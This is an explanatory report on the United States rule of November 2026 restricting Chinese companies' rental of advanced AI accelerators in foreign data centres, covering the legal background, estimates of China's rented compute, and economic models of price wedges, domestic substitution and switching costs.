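# Restricting cloud access to advanced AI chips: effects on prices, domestic cloud investment and choice of hardware

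## What compute denial is and how the rules work

Compute denial means that a government, chip maker or cloud company stops some customers from renting advanced AI chips. Many companies that build or run AI models do not own the hardware they use. They rent it by the hour or for years at a time, often from data centres in another country. The largest case so far began on 19 November 2026, when a United States rule came into force that limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent from data centres abroad. Compute denial may raise the prices that excluded customers pay, push their own country to build more cloud capacity, or lead them to use different chips. The size of each effect is disputed, and the United States rule has been in force for only weeks.

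### Renting a chip that one may not buy

The chips at issue are accelerators, processors built for AI's arithmetic, which mostly consists of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), and the dominant maker is Nvidia. Its H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and its newer B200 and B300 are from the Blackwell generation. AMD, another American company, sells rival chips. In China, Huawei, Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba design their own, which count there as domestic accelerators. Programs use Nvidia's chips through software called CUDA and Huawei's through software called CANN, so a customer who changes chips usually has to change code as well. Developers use accelerators for training, which builds a model, and for inference, which runs the finished model for its users.

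With remote access, a customer rents accelerators over a network, sending them programs and data and getting results back, while the chips stay where they are. Rentals are usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator for one hour, so a customer who rents 1,000 chips for a 30-day month buys 720,000 GPU-hours. The sellers include large companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and newer ones called neoclouds, whose main business is renting out accelerators. The price wedge is any extra amount that customers shut out by a law or a supplier pay, compared with other customers, for the same computing power.

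Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent advanced chips abroad that US law stopped them from buying. A Singapore data-centre executive quoted by TechSpot called this "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a lawful arrangement. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani, a South-East Asian cloud company. Reuters relayed the report in *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* but could not verify it.

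The US Export Administration Regulations govern the movement of goods, software and technology out of the United States, between foreign countries, or from one holder to another inside a foreign country. Renting access to a chip moves none of these. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, took that view in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that a provider of computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

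Governments, chip suppliers and cloud providers can each stop a customer from renting chips. The United States did so by law in November 2026. Nvidia did so through its terms of sale, telling cloud companies to find most of their business outside China, according to press reports. In early November 2026, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent, the Chinese internet company, after US officials had expressed concerns, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. A provider's refusal can therefore result from government pressure, as Oracle's did.

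### The law before November 2026

On 7 October 2022 BIS released controls on advanced chips bound for China, and a year later it tightened them in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2022 version restricted chips based on both their arithmetic speed and the speed of their links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, which had the same arithmetic speed as the restricted chips but slower links, and sold them lawfully in China for a year. In the 2023 version BIS dropped the link speed test and added a limit on performance density, so that buyers could not get the same computing power by combining more, smaller chips (Mondaq, *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions*, 2023). Nvidia next designed the H20, with roughly 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200, and sold it to Chinese buyers until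 April 2025. Chips like these, weak enough or modified enough to be sold lawfully to a restricted country, are called compliant chips.

The 2023 rule also required a supplier to get a licence before shipping a controlled chip to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, even if the receiving unit was in Malaysia or Ireland. BIS would normally refuse the licence. But the text covered chips "for an entity" of that kind, and did not expressly mention computing power that a third party sold to such an entity. According to lawyers writing in the National Law Review (2026), demand for the chips then fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, which became top ten importers while operators there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

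In May 2025, BIS warned about this trade but did not forbid it, and ordinary commercial rental continued. When it announced that it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for chips, it also issued a policy statement on red flags, which oblige a seller to ask questions. Supplying a cloud provider that trains models for Chinese companies would count as a red flag for prohibited military-intelligence or weapons uses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025).

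The US loosened its policy on chip sales in January 2026. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to export certain chips to users in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US rules, is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies comfortably, with a TPP of about 15,832, and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919, but Nvidia's Blackwell chips do not qualify.

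The exporter must certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders and that the sale will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users. It may ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. A US-headquartered laboratory must first test the chips in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep out prohibited remote users, and the application must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS therefore already sought to control chip rental, at least where the chips would be located in China. The White House also collects a 25% fee on each chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*.

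The January rule eased the review of exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, but kept the presumption of denial for the foreign units of Chinese companies. According to ChinaTalk, a House disclosure of 19 November showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS had returned every application without action.

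Some companies had assumed that the May 2025 pause in enforcement also suspended the licence requirement for such foreign units, and BIS issued guidance correcting them on 31 May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the pause did not affect it. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) traces the requirement to November 2023. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS allowed "bona fide" data-centre operators, a term it did not define, to keep using the chips they held "until further notice". The guidance dealt with who may receive chips, so after May 2026 a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary clearly needed a licence to take delivery of an H100 but could still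 rent one locally.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill meant to settle the matter, would extend the export-control statute to access through cloud services. An earlier version stalled in the Senate. A revised one has passed the House with support from both parties, but industry groups and foreign governments object to so broad a new power over a cross-border service, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill, which has not become law, and this leaves a legal question over everything the agency did next. WilmerHale takes the lobbying as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new statute, and doubts that it has authority for every part of the rule it later issued.

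### The rule of November 2026

BIS released "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" on 16 November 2026 and published it in the official register on 19 November, the day it took effect. It is an interim final rule, which binds immediately while the agency collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026).

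Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced accelerators, or servers that contain them, needs a licence if they know the hardware will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. The duty falls on the chip seller, the server maker and the data-centre operator. The rule does not forbid Chinese companies to rent computing power, but it affects them when providers refuse to serve them.

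The restricted countries are Macau and the members of Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed states. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists 24 of them, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus and Venezuela. A company counts as restricted if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's are in one of these places, so ByteDance's Singapore arm counts as Chinese. The rule also covers rentals by intermediaries, such as a European firm that rents the chips and uses them to train models for a Chinese company, or supplies models to one.

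The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the ratings of all the chips to which the restricted companies have access. TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions a second, times the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 manages about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, and 1,979 times 8 gives its rating of 15,832. Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's rating gives the number that a data centre may not pass without a licence, which the National Law Review lawyers worked out:

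| Accelerator | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, so three racks stay under the threshold and a fourth crosses it. Four racks is very little by industry standards. ByteDance's reported 36,000 B200s in Malaysia would come to about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. An operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings, because BIS counts "linked" data centres together, meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as one pool.

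The rules rely heavily on a knowledge test, under which a seller such as Dell must find out who rents the chips it supplies to a data centre. The seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including whether persons from restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any customer, and be able to give those records to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, the law presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt first.

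Chips already installed can also fall under the rule. If an operator that has served only European clients later sells more than the threshold to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its authorisation. This applies even if the current operator had no part in the original import (see also a separate article in the National Law Review, 2026). Suppliers must warn buyers of this requirement in writing.

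BIS decides applications case by case, and the rule lists no factors for these decisions. BIS expects about a hundred more applications a year, according to ChinaTalk. A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted companies and wants to continue must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or face restrictions on future exports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the rule does not define "significant volume", though the 12 million figure is a reasonable guess. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says it is unclear which existing arrangements get the 90 days at all. A cloud executive told the Financial Times that nobody knew how to apply, according to Tom's Hardware.

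The one exception to the licence requirement is for computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", software that ranks, filters or suggests products and content to users, as a shopping site or video feed does. Anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must report the arrangement to BIS, with the customer's name and the amount of computing power. Katten points to a contradiction: BIS wrote in the preamble that operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence, but the operative text exempts them. How BIS resolves this will matter most to ByteDance. DayOne, which runs two of the largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, earns 69% of its revenue from one global company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. A single cluster can run a video feed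 and train a chatbot at different times, and it is doubtful that BIS could tell from a supplier's report which it was doing.

A second part of the rule now requires a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be diverted to prohibited users. Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The exemption covers only delivery, so an American company's data centre in Malaysia can receive its chips without a licence and still breach the rule by renting too many of them to a Chinese customer. A third part restricts foreign factories that make chips for Chinese designers, which affects China's supply of domestic accelerators more than it affects renting.

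The new section governs exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it does not cover chips in data centres inside the United States. Under the current wording, a Chinese company can rent from a Virginia data centre the same B300s that it can no longer easily rent in Johor. ChinaTalk's writers expect BIS to clarify the point.

### The older control and Nvidia's 51% condition

BIS also reinterpreted the 2023 rule. It wrote in the preamble that chips "for an entity" from a restricted country had always included chips for a data centre where such an entity bought the hardware, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of the total computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as saying that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to direct recipients. BIS advises companies in breach to report themselves. On this interpretation,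 some of the leases that operators had thought lawful since 2023 were violations all along. The interpretation is hard to reconcile with the advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014, and the National Law Review lawyers are openly sarcastic about it.

Nvidia had by then set a similar threshold of its own. According to the Financial Times, which cited five people familiar with the matter, Nvidia told cloud providers that at least 51% of their business must be with customers outside China. Sales staff and regional managers gave the instruction verbally in the summer of 2026. It applies worldwide, but only to future contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes the 51% as a share of revenue, while Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure* and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* describe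 it as a share of services. The two measures could differ if Chinese customers pay more per hour. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. This year it has also more than halved the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its chips.

A cloud that meets Nvidia's 51% condition can still break the November rule. Keeping Chinese customers to 49% of its business would probably keep it clear of BIS's majority-user test, although that test applies to a single data centre and the cloud could still fill one with a Chinese tenant. The new limit of 12 million TPP is far stricter. A provider with 10,000 H100s in one place that rents 4,900 of them to a Chinese client would meet Nvidia's condition but exceed the limit more than six times over. For large providers, Nvidia's condition now adds little to the law, except in the United States and wherever BIS grants licences.

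### How much computing power China rents abroad

How much the rule can affect Chinese companies depends on how much computing power they rent, which nobody has measured directly. The available figures are model estimates, usually given in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations divided by the H100's. This unit ignores memory and software, so it understates the capability of chips like the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but very good at inference.

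ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026, gives the estimate with the fullest published working. It adds up four sources of supply to reach about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic accelerators account for about 904,000, lawfully purchased foreign chips for 460,000 and smuggled chips for 452,000. Chips rented abroad are the largest source, at about 1,026,000, or a little over a third of the total. Their number is also the least certain, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million, which would put their share between a quarter and a half if the other three sources stayed at their central values.

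The rented figure came from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which the modeller gives each unknown quantity a range, draws random values many times and looks at the spread of the results. The inputs were known or reported clusters, above all one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, projects by Tencent and Alibaba, allowances for data centres elsewhere based on tender documents, and a multiplier, necessarily a guess, for clusters that nobody had found. A colleague who worked backwards from what China's models would need to train and run also arrived at about 2.8 million. That supports the total but doesn't test how much of it is rented.

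By November, ChinaTalk had a new model that put the rented share at roughly a fifth of all Chinese computing power. The rented pool is larger in the new estimate, at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, so the lower share does not indicate a decline in renting. If that pool is a fifth of the total, the total is near 6 million, more than double the April figure. Some of the increase must be new chips, but the change of model probably explains much of such a large jump in seven months.

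The more important figure is the rented share of the computing power that can train the most advanced models. ChinaTalk puts it at a third, because it counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for such training and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than domestic ones. ChinaTalk calls the November numbers illustrative. The April article had suggested that delays over long distances would probably keep Chinese firms from using foreign clusters for large training runs. That seems doubtful, because the delay that matters in training is between chips in the same cluster. A reader replied at the time that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the more likely obstacle.

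The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom* (2026) reports an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cited by the bank Natixis. It says that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32% by 2027, with about two-thirds of the rented power in South-East Asia. The 23% is close to ChinaTalk's fifth, but the newspaper gives neither a method nor a range, so the two figures may agree only because they rest on the same few known sites. The 32% is a forecast of what would have happened if renting had stayed open.

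Three data centres in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that the research group Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants, according to ChinaTalk. Sites in Johor and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026, which would make more than half of the rented pool less than a year old. Smaller rentals, spread over neoclouds in many countries, are much harder to count. During research for the April estimate, none of the four major American cloud providers would say what share of their computing power served Chinese companies.

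## What economics predicts when renting is cut off

Policy debate about AI chips relies on static estimates of capacity, according to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Such estimates leave out how a restriction changes investment and what people buy instead. Ordinary supply and demand analysis can predict the direction of those changes, and also their size once someone has estimated supply and demand.

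### One market becomes two

As long as anyone may rent anywhere, computing power has roughly one world price. If a GPU-hour cost much more in Shanghai than in Johor, Chinese customers would rent in Johor until the gap closed. Cutting off access stops that trade, so the excluded customers compete for the chips in their own country and the price there rises. Providers abroad have to lower their prices to attract other customers for the freed-up chips.

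The numbers in the following example are invented. Data centres around the world offer 100 units of computing power for rent, and the country that will face denial owns another 40. A unit can be thought of as one accelerator, and p is the price of using it for an hour, in dollars. Customers outside the country want 280 − 40p units. Customers inside it want 100 − 8p. Before denial, total demand must equal the 140 units that exist:

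(280 − 40p) + (100 − 8p) = 140, so p = $5.

At $5 an hour, the country uses 60 units, its own 40 and 20 that it rents abroad, and everyone else uses 80. When the country can no longer rent abroad, it has only its own 40 units, so 100 − 8p = 40 and its price rises to $7.50. Everyone else now has the 20 units it used to rent, so 280 − 40p = 100 and their price falls to $4.50. The gap between the two prices is $3 an hour.

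The price rises by half inside the country and falls by only a tenth outside it, partly because the 20 units were a third of what the country used but add only a quarter to what everyone else uses. Demand inside the country also responds less to price. Price elasticity, the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, is about 0.67 inside the country and 2.5 outside at a price of $5. Dividing the percentage change in supply by the elasticity gives the percentage change in price, which is about 50% inside (33 / 0.67) and 10% outside (25 / 2.5).

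Estimates of elasticity for rented accelerators are hard to find. The nearest is in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which puts the short-run elasticity of demand for language models just above one and calls the figure preliminary. Demand for chips follows from demand for what they produce, so the figure is a fair first guess for chips too. With an elasticity of exactly one on both sides at $5, the inside price would rise to $6.67 and the outside price would fall to $3.75. The wedge would be about the same, $2.92, but $1.25 of it would come from the fall in the outside price, against $0.50 in the first case.

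All this assumes a fixed number of chips, which is reasonable for a few months. As *Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) points out, nobody can store an unused accelerator-hour to sell later. An owner with idle chips is therefore better off renting them at almost any price above running costs, mainly electricity, than holding out for the old price. Over a few years, owners can order fewer new chips. If a provider outside the country needs $5 an hour to cover the cost of a new unit, the rental fleet will shrink towards 80 units and the outside price will climb back to $5.

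Growth in demand can hide the fall in the outside price. If demand outside rises by 20 units at every price, the price there returns to $5 even though no provider has withdrawn a chip. In a fast-growing market, the effect of denial may therefore appear only as a slower rise in prices, so comparing the two markets at the same moment is better than comparing prices before and after a ban, which can mislead. Prices in the denied market also become more volatile, because it can no longer draw on the world's chips when demand jumps. Eight extra units of demand would have raised the single world price by 17 cents, but they raise the inside price by a dollar.

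Denial also moves money between buyers and sellers. Customers in the denied country are $125 an hour worse off because they pay more for 40 units and go without 20, while the owners of those 40 units collect an extra $100. Elsewhere, customers gain $45 and providers lose $50. Overall, the denied country loses $25 an hour and the rest of the world loses $5, so a government that imposes denial needs a reason other than income.

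Larger models give the same result, with one exception. In *Technology, Geopolitics, and Trade*, a Federal Reserve working paper, the United States has no motive for export controls if governments value only consumption, but that changes once they also give weight to national security. The exception is *Sabotage as Industrial Policy* (Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, 2024), which studies policies that lower a rival's productivity. It finds that in semiconductors, partial sabotage would reduce US real income but comprehensive sabotage would raise it, because production would move and the terms of trade would improve. That gain depends on where chips are made, so it has little bearing on who rents them.

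### Leaks and substitutes

Some computing power usually gets through, under a licence, through an exemption such as the one for recommender systems, or by evasion. If 5 units still reach the denied country, it has 45 in total and the price there is $6.88 an hour. Other customers have 95 and pay $4.63. Whoever arranges the 5 units can buy at $4.63 and sell at $6.88, a margin of $2.25 an hour on each. As enforcement improves and fewer units get through, the margin rises towards $3, which increases the reward for evading the restriction.

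Substitutes limit the price more firmly than leaks do. Suppose customers inside the country can get as many domestic chips as they want, at $6 an hour for the same useful work. Nobody will then pay more than $6 an hour for a foreign chip. At that price customers want 52 units, so domestic capacity grows by 12, and the price stays at $6 however strict the denial is.

| Case | Price inside | Price elsewhere | Price wedge | Units used inside |
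|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denial | $5.00 | $5.00 | none | 60 |
| Complete denial | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.00 | 40 |
| 5 units still arrive | $6.88 | $4.63 | $2.25 | 45 |
| Domestic chips at $6 | $6.00 | $4.50 | $1.50 | 52 |

If 5 foreign units leak in while domestic chips cap the price at $6, the inside price stays at $6 and the country builds 7 new units of its own instead of 12. Once a good substitute exists, stricter enforcement increases domestic capacity without changing the price.

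The weak point in this argument is the phrase "in any quantity", because investors drawn by a high price still need chips to buy. If domestic factories can supply only 4 extra units, the inside price falls only to $7. If they can supply none, it stays at $7.50 and the owners of existing chips collect the difference. Chip supply in general responds slowly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes the supply chain as "highly inelastic", with a few firms controlling several key steps. A new fabrication plant costs about $20 billion, according to Bown and Wang (2024). China also faces controls on the tools that such plants need. Those controls have held back its production of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need beside them, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed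 Chinese AI*. The United States therefore limits the substitute as well as the rental, which raises the ceiling on the inside price or removes it.

### The cost of changing hardware

The $6 ceiling also depends on customers being able to switch chips for free. They have to rewrite and test code, retrain staff and put up with faults, and most of that cost is the same whether they run ten chips or ten thousand. Suppose, again with invented figures, that moving from Nvidia's software to Huawei's costs a company $1 million. With foreign chips at $7.50 and domestic ones at $6, the company saves $1.50 per GPU-hour by using domestic chips. It needs about 667,000 GPU-hours to recover the $1 million, which takes about four weeks with 1,000 chips running nonstop, or nine months with 100.

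The most each customer will pay for an hour on a foreign chip is therefore $6 plus its switching cost divided by the chip-hours it expects to use. For a company that runs 1,000 chips all year, that comes to $6.11. For a company that wants ten chips for a month, switching would add $139 to every chip-hour, so it will stay on foreign chips at almost any price or go without. Large, steady users should switch first, and occasional users should pay the widest price wedge.

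This differs from the usual division of the cloud market. *Agora* (2025), a proposal for charging customers by what their programs consume, draws on a survey of ten providers and describes customers who rent through self-service on flexible terms as the most sensitive to price and the most able to switch easily. But they can switch easily only between sellers of the same chips, so a small customer who can change neoclouds in an afternoon may still be unable to afford to leave CUDA.

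Switching costs also make some moves hard to reverse. Suppose a company uses 800,000 GPU-hours a year and plans a year ahead. During a ban, moving to domestic chips would save it $1.2 million, more than the $1 million cost of switching, so it moves. A year later the ban ends and foreign chips cost $5 again. Moving back would save $800,000, so if that also costs $1 million, the company stays with domestic chips. The effect is weaker for companies that expected a short ban, since they could have kept their old code and moved back more cheaply.

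### How a temporary ban can last

Learning by doing, in which a producer's costs fall as it makes more of a product, can have a similar effect on the supply side. Bown and Wang count it as important in chipmaking. While customers can rent foreign chips at $5, few will pay $6 for domestic ones, so domestic makers get little practice. Cutting off access to foreign chips gives them customers. If their costs fall by a fifth each time their total output doubles, one doubling brings $6 down to $4.80, which is below the old world price, so they can still compete after the ban ends. If the ban ends when they have only reached $5.40, they lose their customers and the chance to reduce costs further through practice.

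Losing a foreign supplier can lead to lasting growth in local industry, but a supplier who returns with low prices can undo much of it. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites the economist Réka Juhász, who found that the blockade of France in the Napoleonic Wars led spinners to adopt machines for cotton, with lasting effects on where industry grew. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) studies China's restriction of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and catalysts. China cut its export quota for the second half of 2010 by 72%, and prices rose by factors of 10 to 45. New supply took at least two years to reach the market, and the new mines ran below their planned capacity. After China lifted the quotas in 2015, the surge in rare-earth patents outside China faded, the main American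 mine closed that same year in a bankruptcy, and production still depends on China.

AI chips probably fall between these cases. Chinese chipmakers have much to learn, as the cotton spinners did. Nvidia would be a formidable competitor if it returned, but the Chinese government could keep it out, as French import bans kept out British yarn.

### Acting before a ban

People who expect to lose access may respond before they lose it. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this with one dominant country, the hegemon, that controls an input others need. First, each government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own firms. The hegemon then threatens to withhold the input unless foreign firms do as it asks. A firm gives in as long as complying costs less than losing the input, so the hegemon's power over it is the difference between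 the firm's value with the input and without it.

Economies of scale widen the gap. A payment system, the main example, works better the more people use it, so any rival is small and poor by comparison. Governments that foresee threats subsidise a home alternative and discourage use of the foreign one, although both are costly. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, and all of them would have been better off with no coercion and no defences against it. The hegemon would also gain from a binding promise to limit its threats, because other countries would then have less reason to leave. Its power rises steeply near full control, so a hegemon with 95% of the supply has much more power than one with 85%, and a modest alternative can protect a country well.

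Much of this fits accelerators. Programmers write for CUDA partly because so many others do, which is the same kind of scale effect. But the hegemon in the model makes threats to win a concession, whereas the November rule withholds computing power on security grounds. The paper's estimates of power, moreover, concern finance and manufacturing. The timing carries over best, because a government or company that thinks it may lose access has a reason to pay for a worse alternative now.

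The two-market example shows how strong that reason is. Suppose investors must buy domestic chips, at a cost equal to $6 an hour, before they know whether there will be a ban. The first new unit earns $7.50 an hour with a ban and $5 without one, so it breaks even if the chance of a ban is 40%. At a 50% chance, investors add fewer than 4 units, compared with 12 if they were sure of a ban, because each new unit lowers the price the next one can earn. The same calculation applies after a ban has begun if investors doubt that it will last. A government that keeps reversing its policy therefore causes some of the domestic building that a firm ban would cause, while denying less access to chips. According to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on security law, Washington's reversals risk "the worst of both worlds" for a different reason, because American companies cannot plan their research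 spending around a market that opens and shuts.

Buyers in China show signs of such hedging. They have turned to domestic suppliers of older, simpler chips partly in case new controls cut them off, according to *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS also cites government pressure and the improving quality of Chinese chips, and does not separate the effects of the three causes.

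### What earlier export controls did

Economists have measured several of these effects for goods that cross borders, though not yet for rented computing.

Price wedges can be very large. In 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) reported that European buyers paid about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium, after China restricted exports of them. The gap lasts partly because refining projects outside the dominant supplier cost 20% to more than 150% more to build and about 50% more to run. Rare earths also make up less than 1% of a car's value, so a carmaker will pay very high prices to keep its factory open. Computing power is a large part of an AI company's budget, so the company could not absorb a fivefold price as easily, and the wedge for accelerators should be much smaller.

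Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, studied monthly exports of 32 categories of goods from the semiconductor supply chain between January 2017 and August 2024. They compared goods under US controls with goods and destinations not affected by the controls. US chip exports to China fell by 21%, about as much as an export tax of 4–7% would have reduced them. That wedge is small compared with the one in the example, but the effect on advanced chips alone was surely larger, because customs categories combine them with ordinary chips, which the controls did not cover.

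Other countries meanwhile sold China 66% more chipmaking equipment, with the EU's sales up by 139% and Japan's by 65%. This is the leak in the two-market model, and here it supplied China with machines for making a substitute. Such leaks are less likely with rented computing because the November rule applies to foreign data centres that use American chips, so a Malaysian operator cannot easily replace an American one.

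*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses a database of supply relationships to identify US suppliers of the Chinese firms on BIS's export control lists. It compares these suppliers with similar exporters to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. The suppliers lost 2.5% of their share value in the weeks around a listing, or $130 billion in total, and later had 8.6% less revenue and 6.6% fewer staff. They did not find new customers at home or in allied countries within three years.

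Providers of rented computing should do better than that. A specialised component may have only one buyer, but an accelerator that ran a Chinese company's model can run a German company's if the price is low enough. Providers should lose mainly from lower prices rather than idle chips, except where a data centre is far from other customers or was built for a single tenant.

Suppliers also cut back on Chinese customers that the law did not cover, which is more worrying for Chinese users. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, an earlier version of the paper, Crosignani and colleagues found that affected suppliers ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese firms that were not on any list, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They suggest that suppliers feared resale to listed firms or had become more aware of the risk. Cloud companies have the same reasons for caution,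 since they could lose their supply of chips if they misjudge who owns a customer. A provider may turn away a Chinese start-up that wants 50 accelerators, far below the threshold, and more customers would then lose access than the law requires.

The listed Chinese firms quickly replaced their lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers hardly changed. However, the data cover only the number of supplier relationships, not whether the new suppliers were as good or as cheap.

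Liu and colleagues studied BIS's 2007 tightening of controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed controlling 77 product categories but dropped 18. The study compared Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products with companies that had imported only products in the dropped categories. Imports of the controlled products fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers filled only part of the gap. The affected companies raised research spending by 49.1% and filed 41.3% more patents, and their Chinese suppliers' patents on related technology rose by 361%.

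The design is careful, but BIS dropped products partly because they mattered less to the military or were available elsewhere, so the two groups were not quite alike. Patents also measure effort, and many never become a product. The study supports the view that denial makes local suppliers try harder. It doesn't show how soon they succeed, which for chips depends on the factories and tools discussed above.

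Customers may also learn to use less of the scarce input. Alfaro and colleagues found that industries outside China did this with rare earths, and in their model the new methods offset almost all of the loss to other countries. Efficiency should lower the price of computing power by less than it lowers the price of rare earths. A carmaker that needs half as much dysprosium per motor does not sell twice as many cars, so its demand for dysprosium falls. If an AI company halves the computing needed per answer, answers become cheaper and people ask for more of them. With an elasticity near one, as Demirer and colleagues estimate, use would roughly double and demand for chips would hardly change. The denied country would get more work out of each accelerator, but the wedge would stay about the same.

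## Prices inside China

In 2024 Chinese customers paid less than others for the same chip, although the two-market example predicts that they would pay more. That September the Financial Times found four small Chinese cloud companies charging about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, from the Nvidia generation before the H100, while small American vendors charged about $10. That is $0.75 per GPU-hour in China and $1.25 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* relayed the figures and put the discount at around 40%.

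Alibaba and ByteDance avoided chips of doubtful origin and asked two to four times the small firms' price, or $12 to $24 an hour for such a server. After discounts, their prices were in line with those of Amazon's cloud, which charged $15 to $32. The cost of obeying the law explains only part of the gap inside China, because large clouds charge more elsewhere too. Amazon's price was 1.5 to 3.2 times that of the small American vendors.

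People in the industry told the newspaper that rents were low because restricted chips were reaching China in large numbers. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) reported that small providers had found ways to get A100s and H100s. Zuhair reported in *NVIDIA's AI Chip Renting Services In China Are Much Cheaper* that a Chinese start-up founder estimated the country held more than 100,000 H100s. An H100 sold there for $23,000 to $30,000, far below its earlier black-market peak, so a large gap between Chinese and foreign prices had opened after the controls and then mostly closed.

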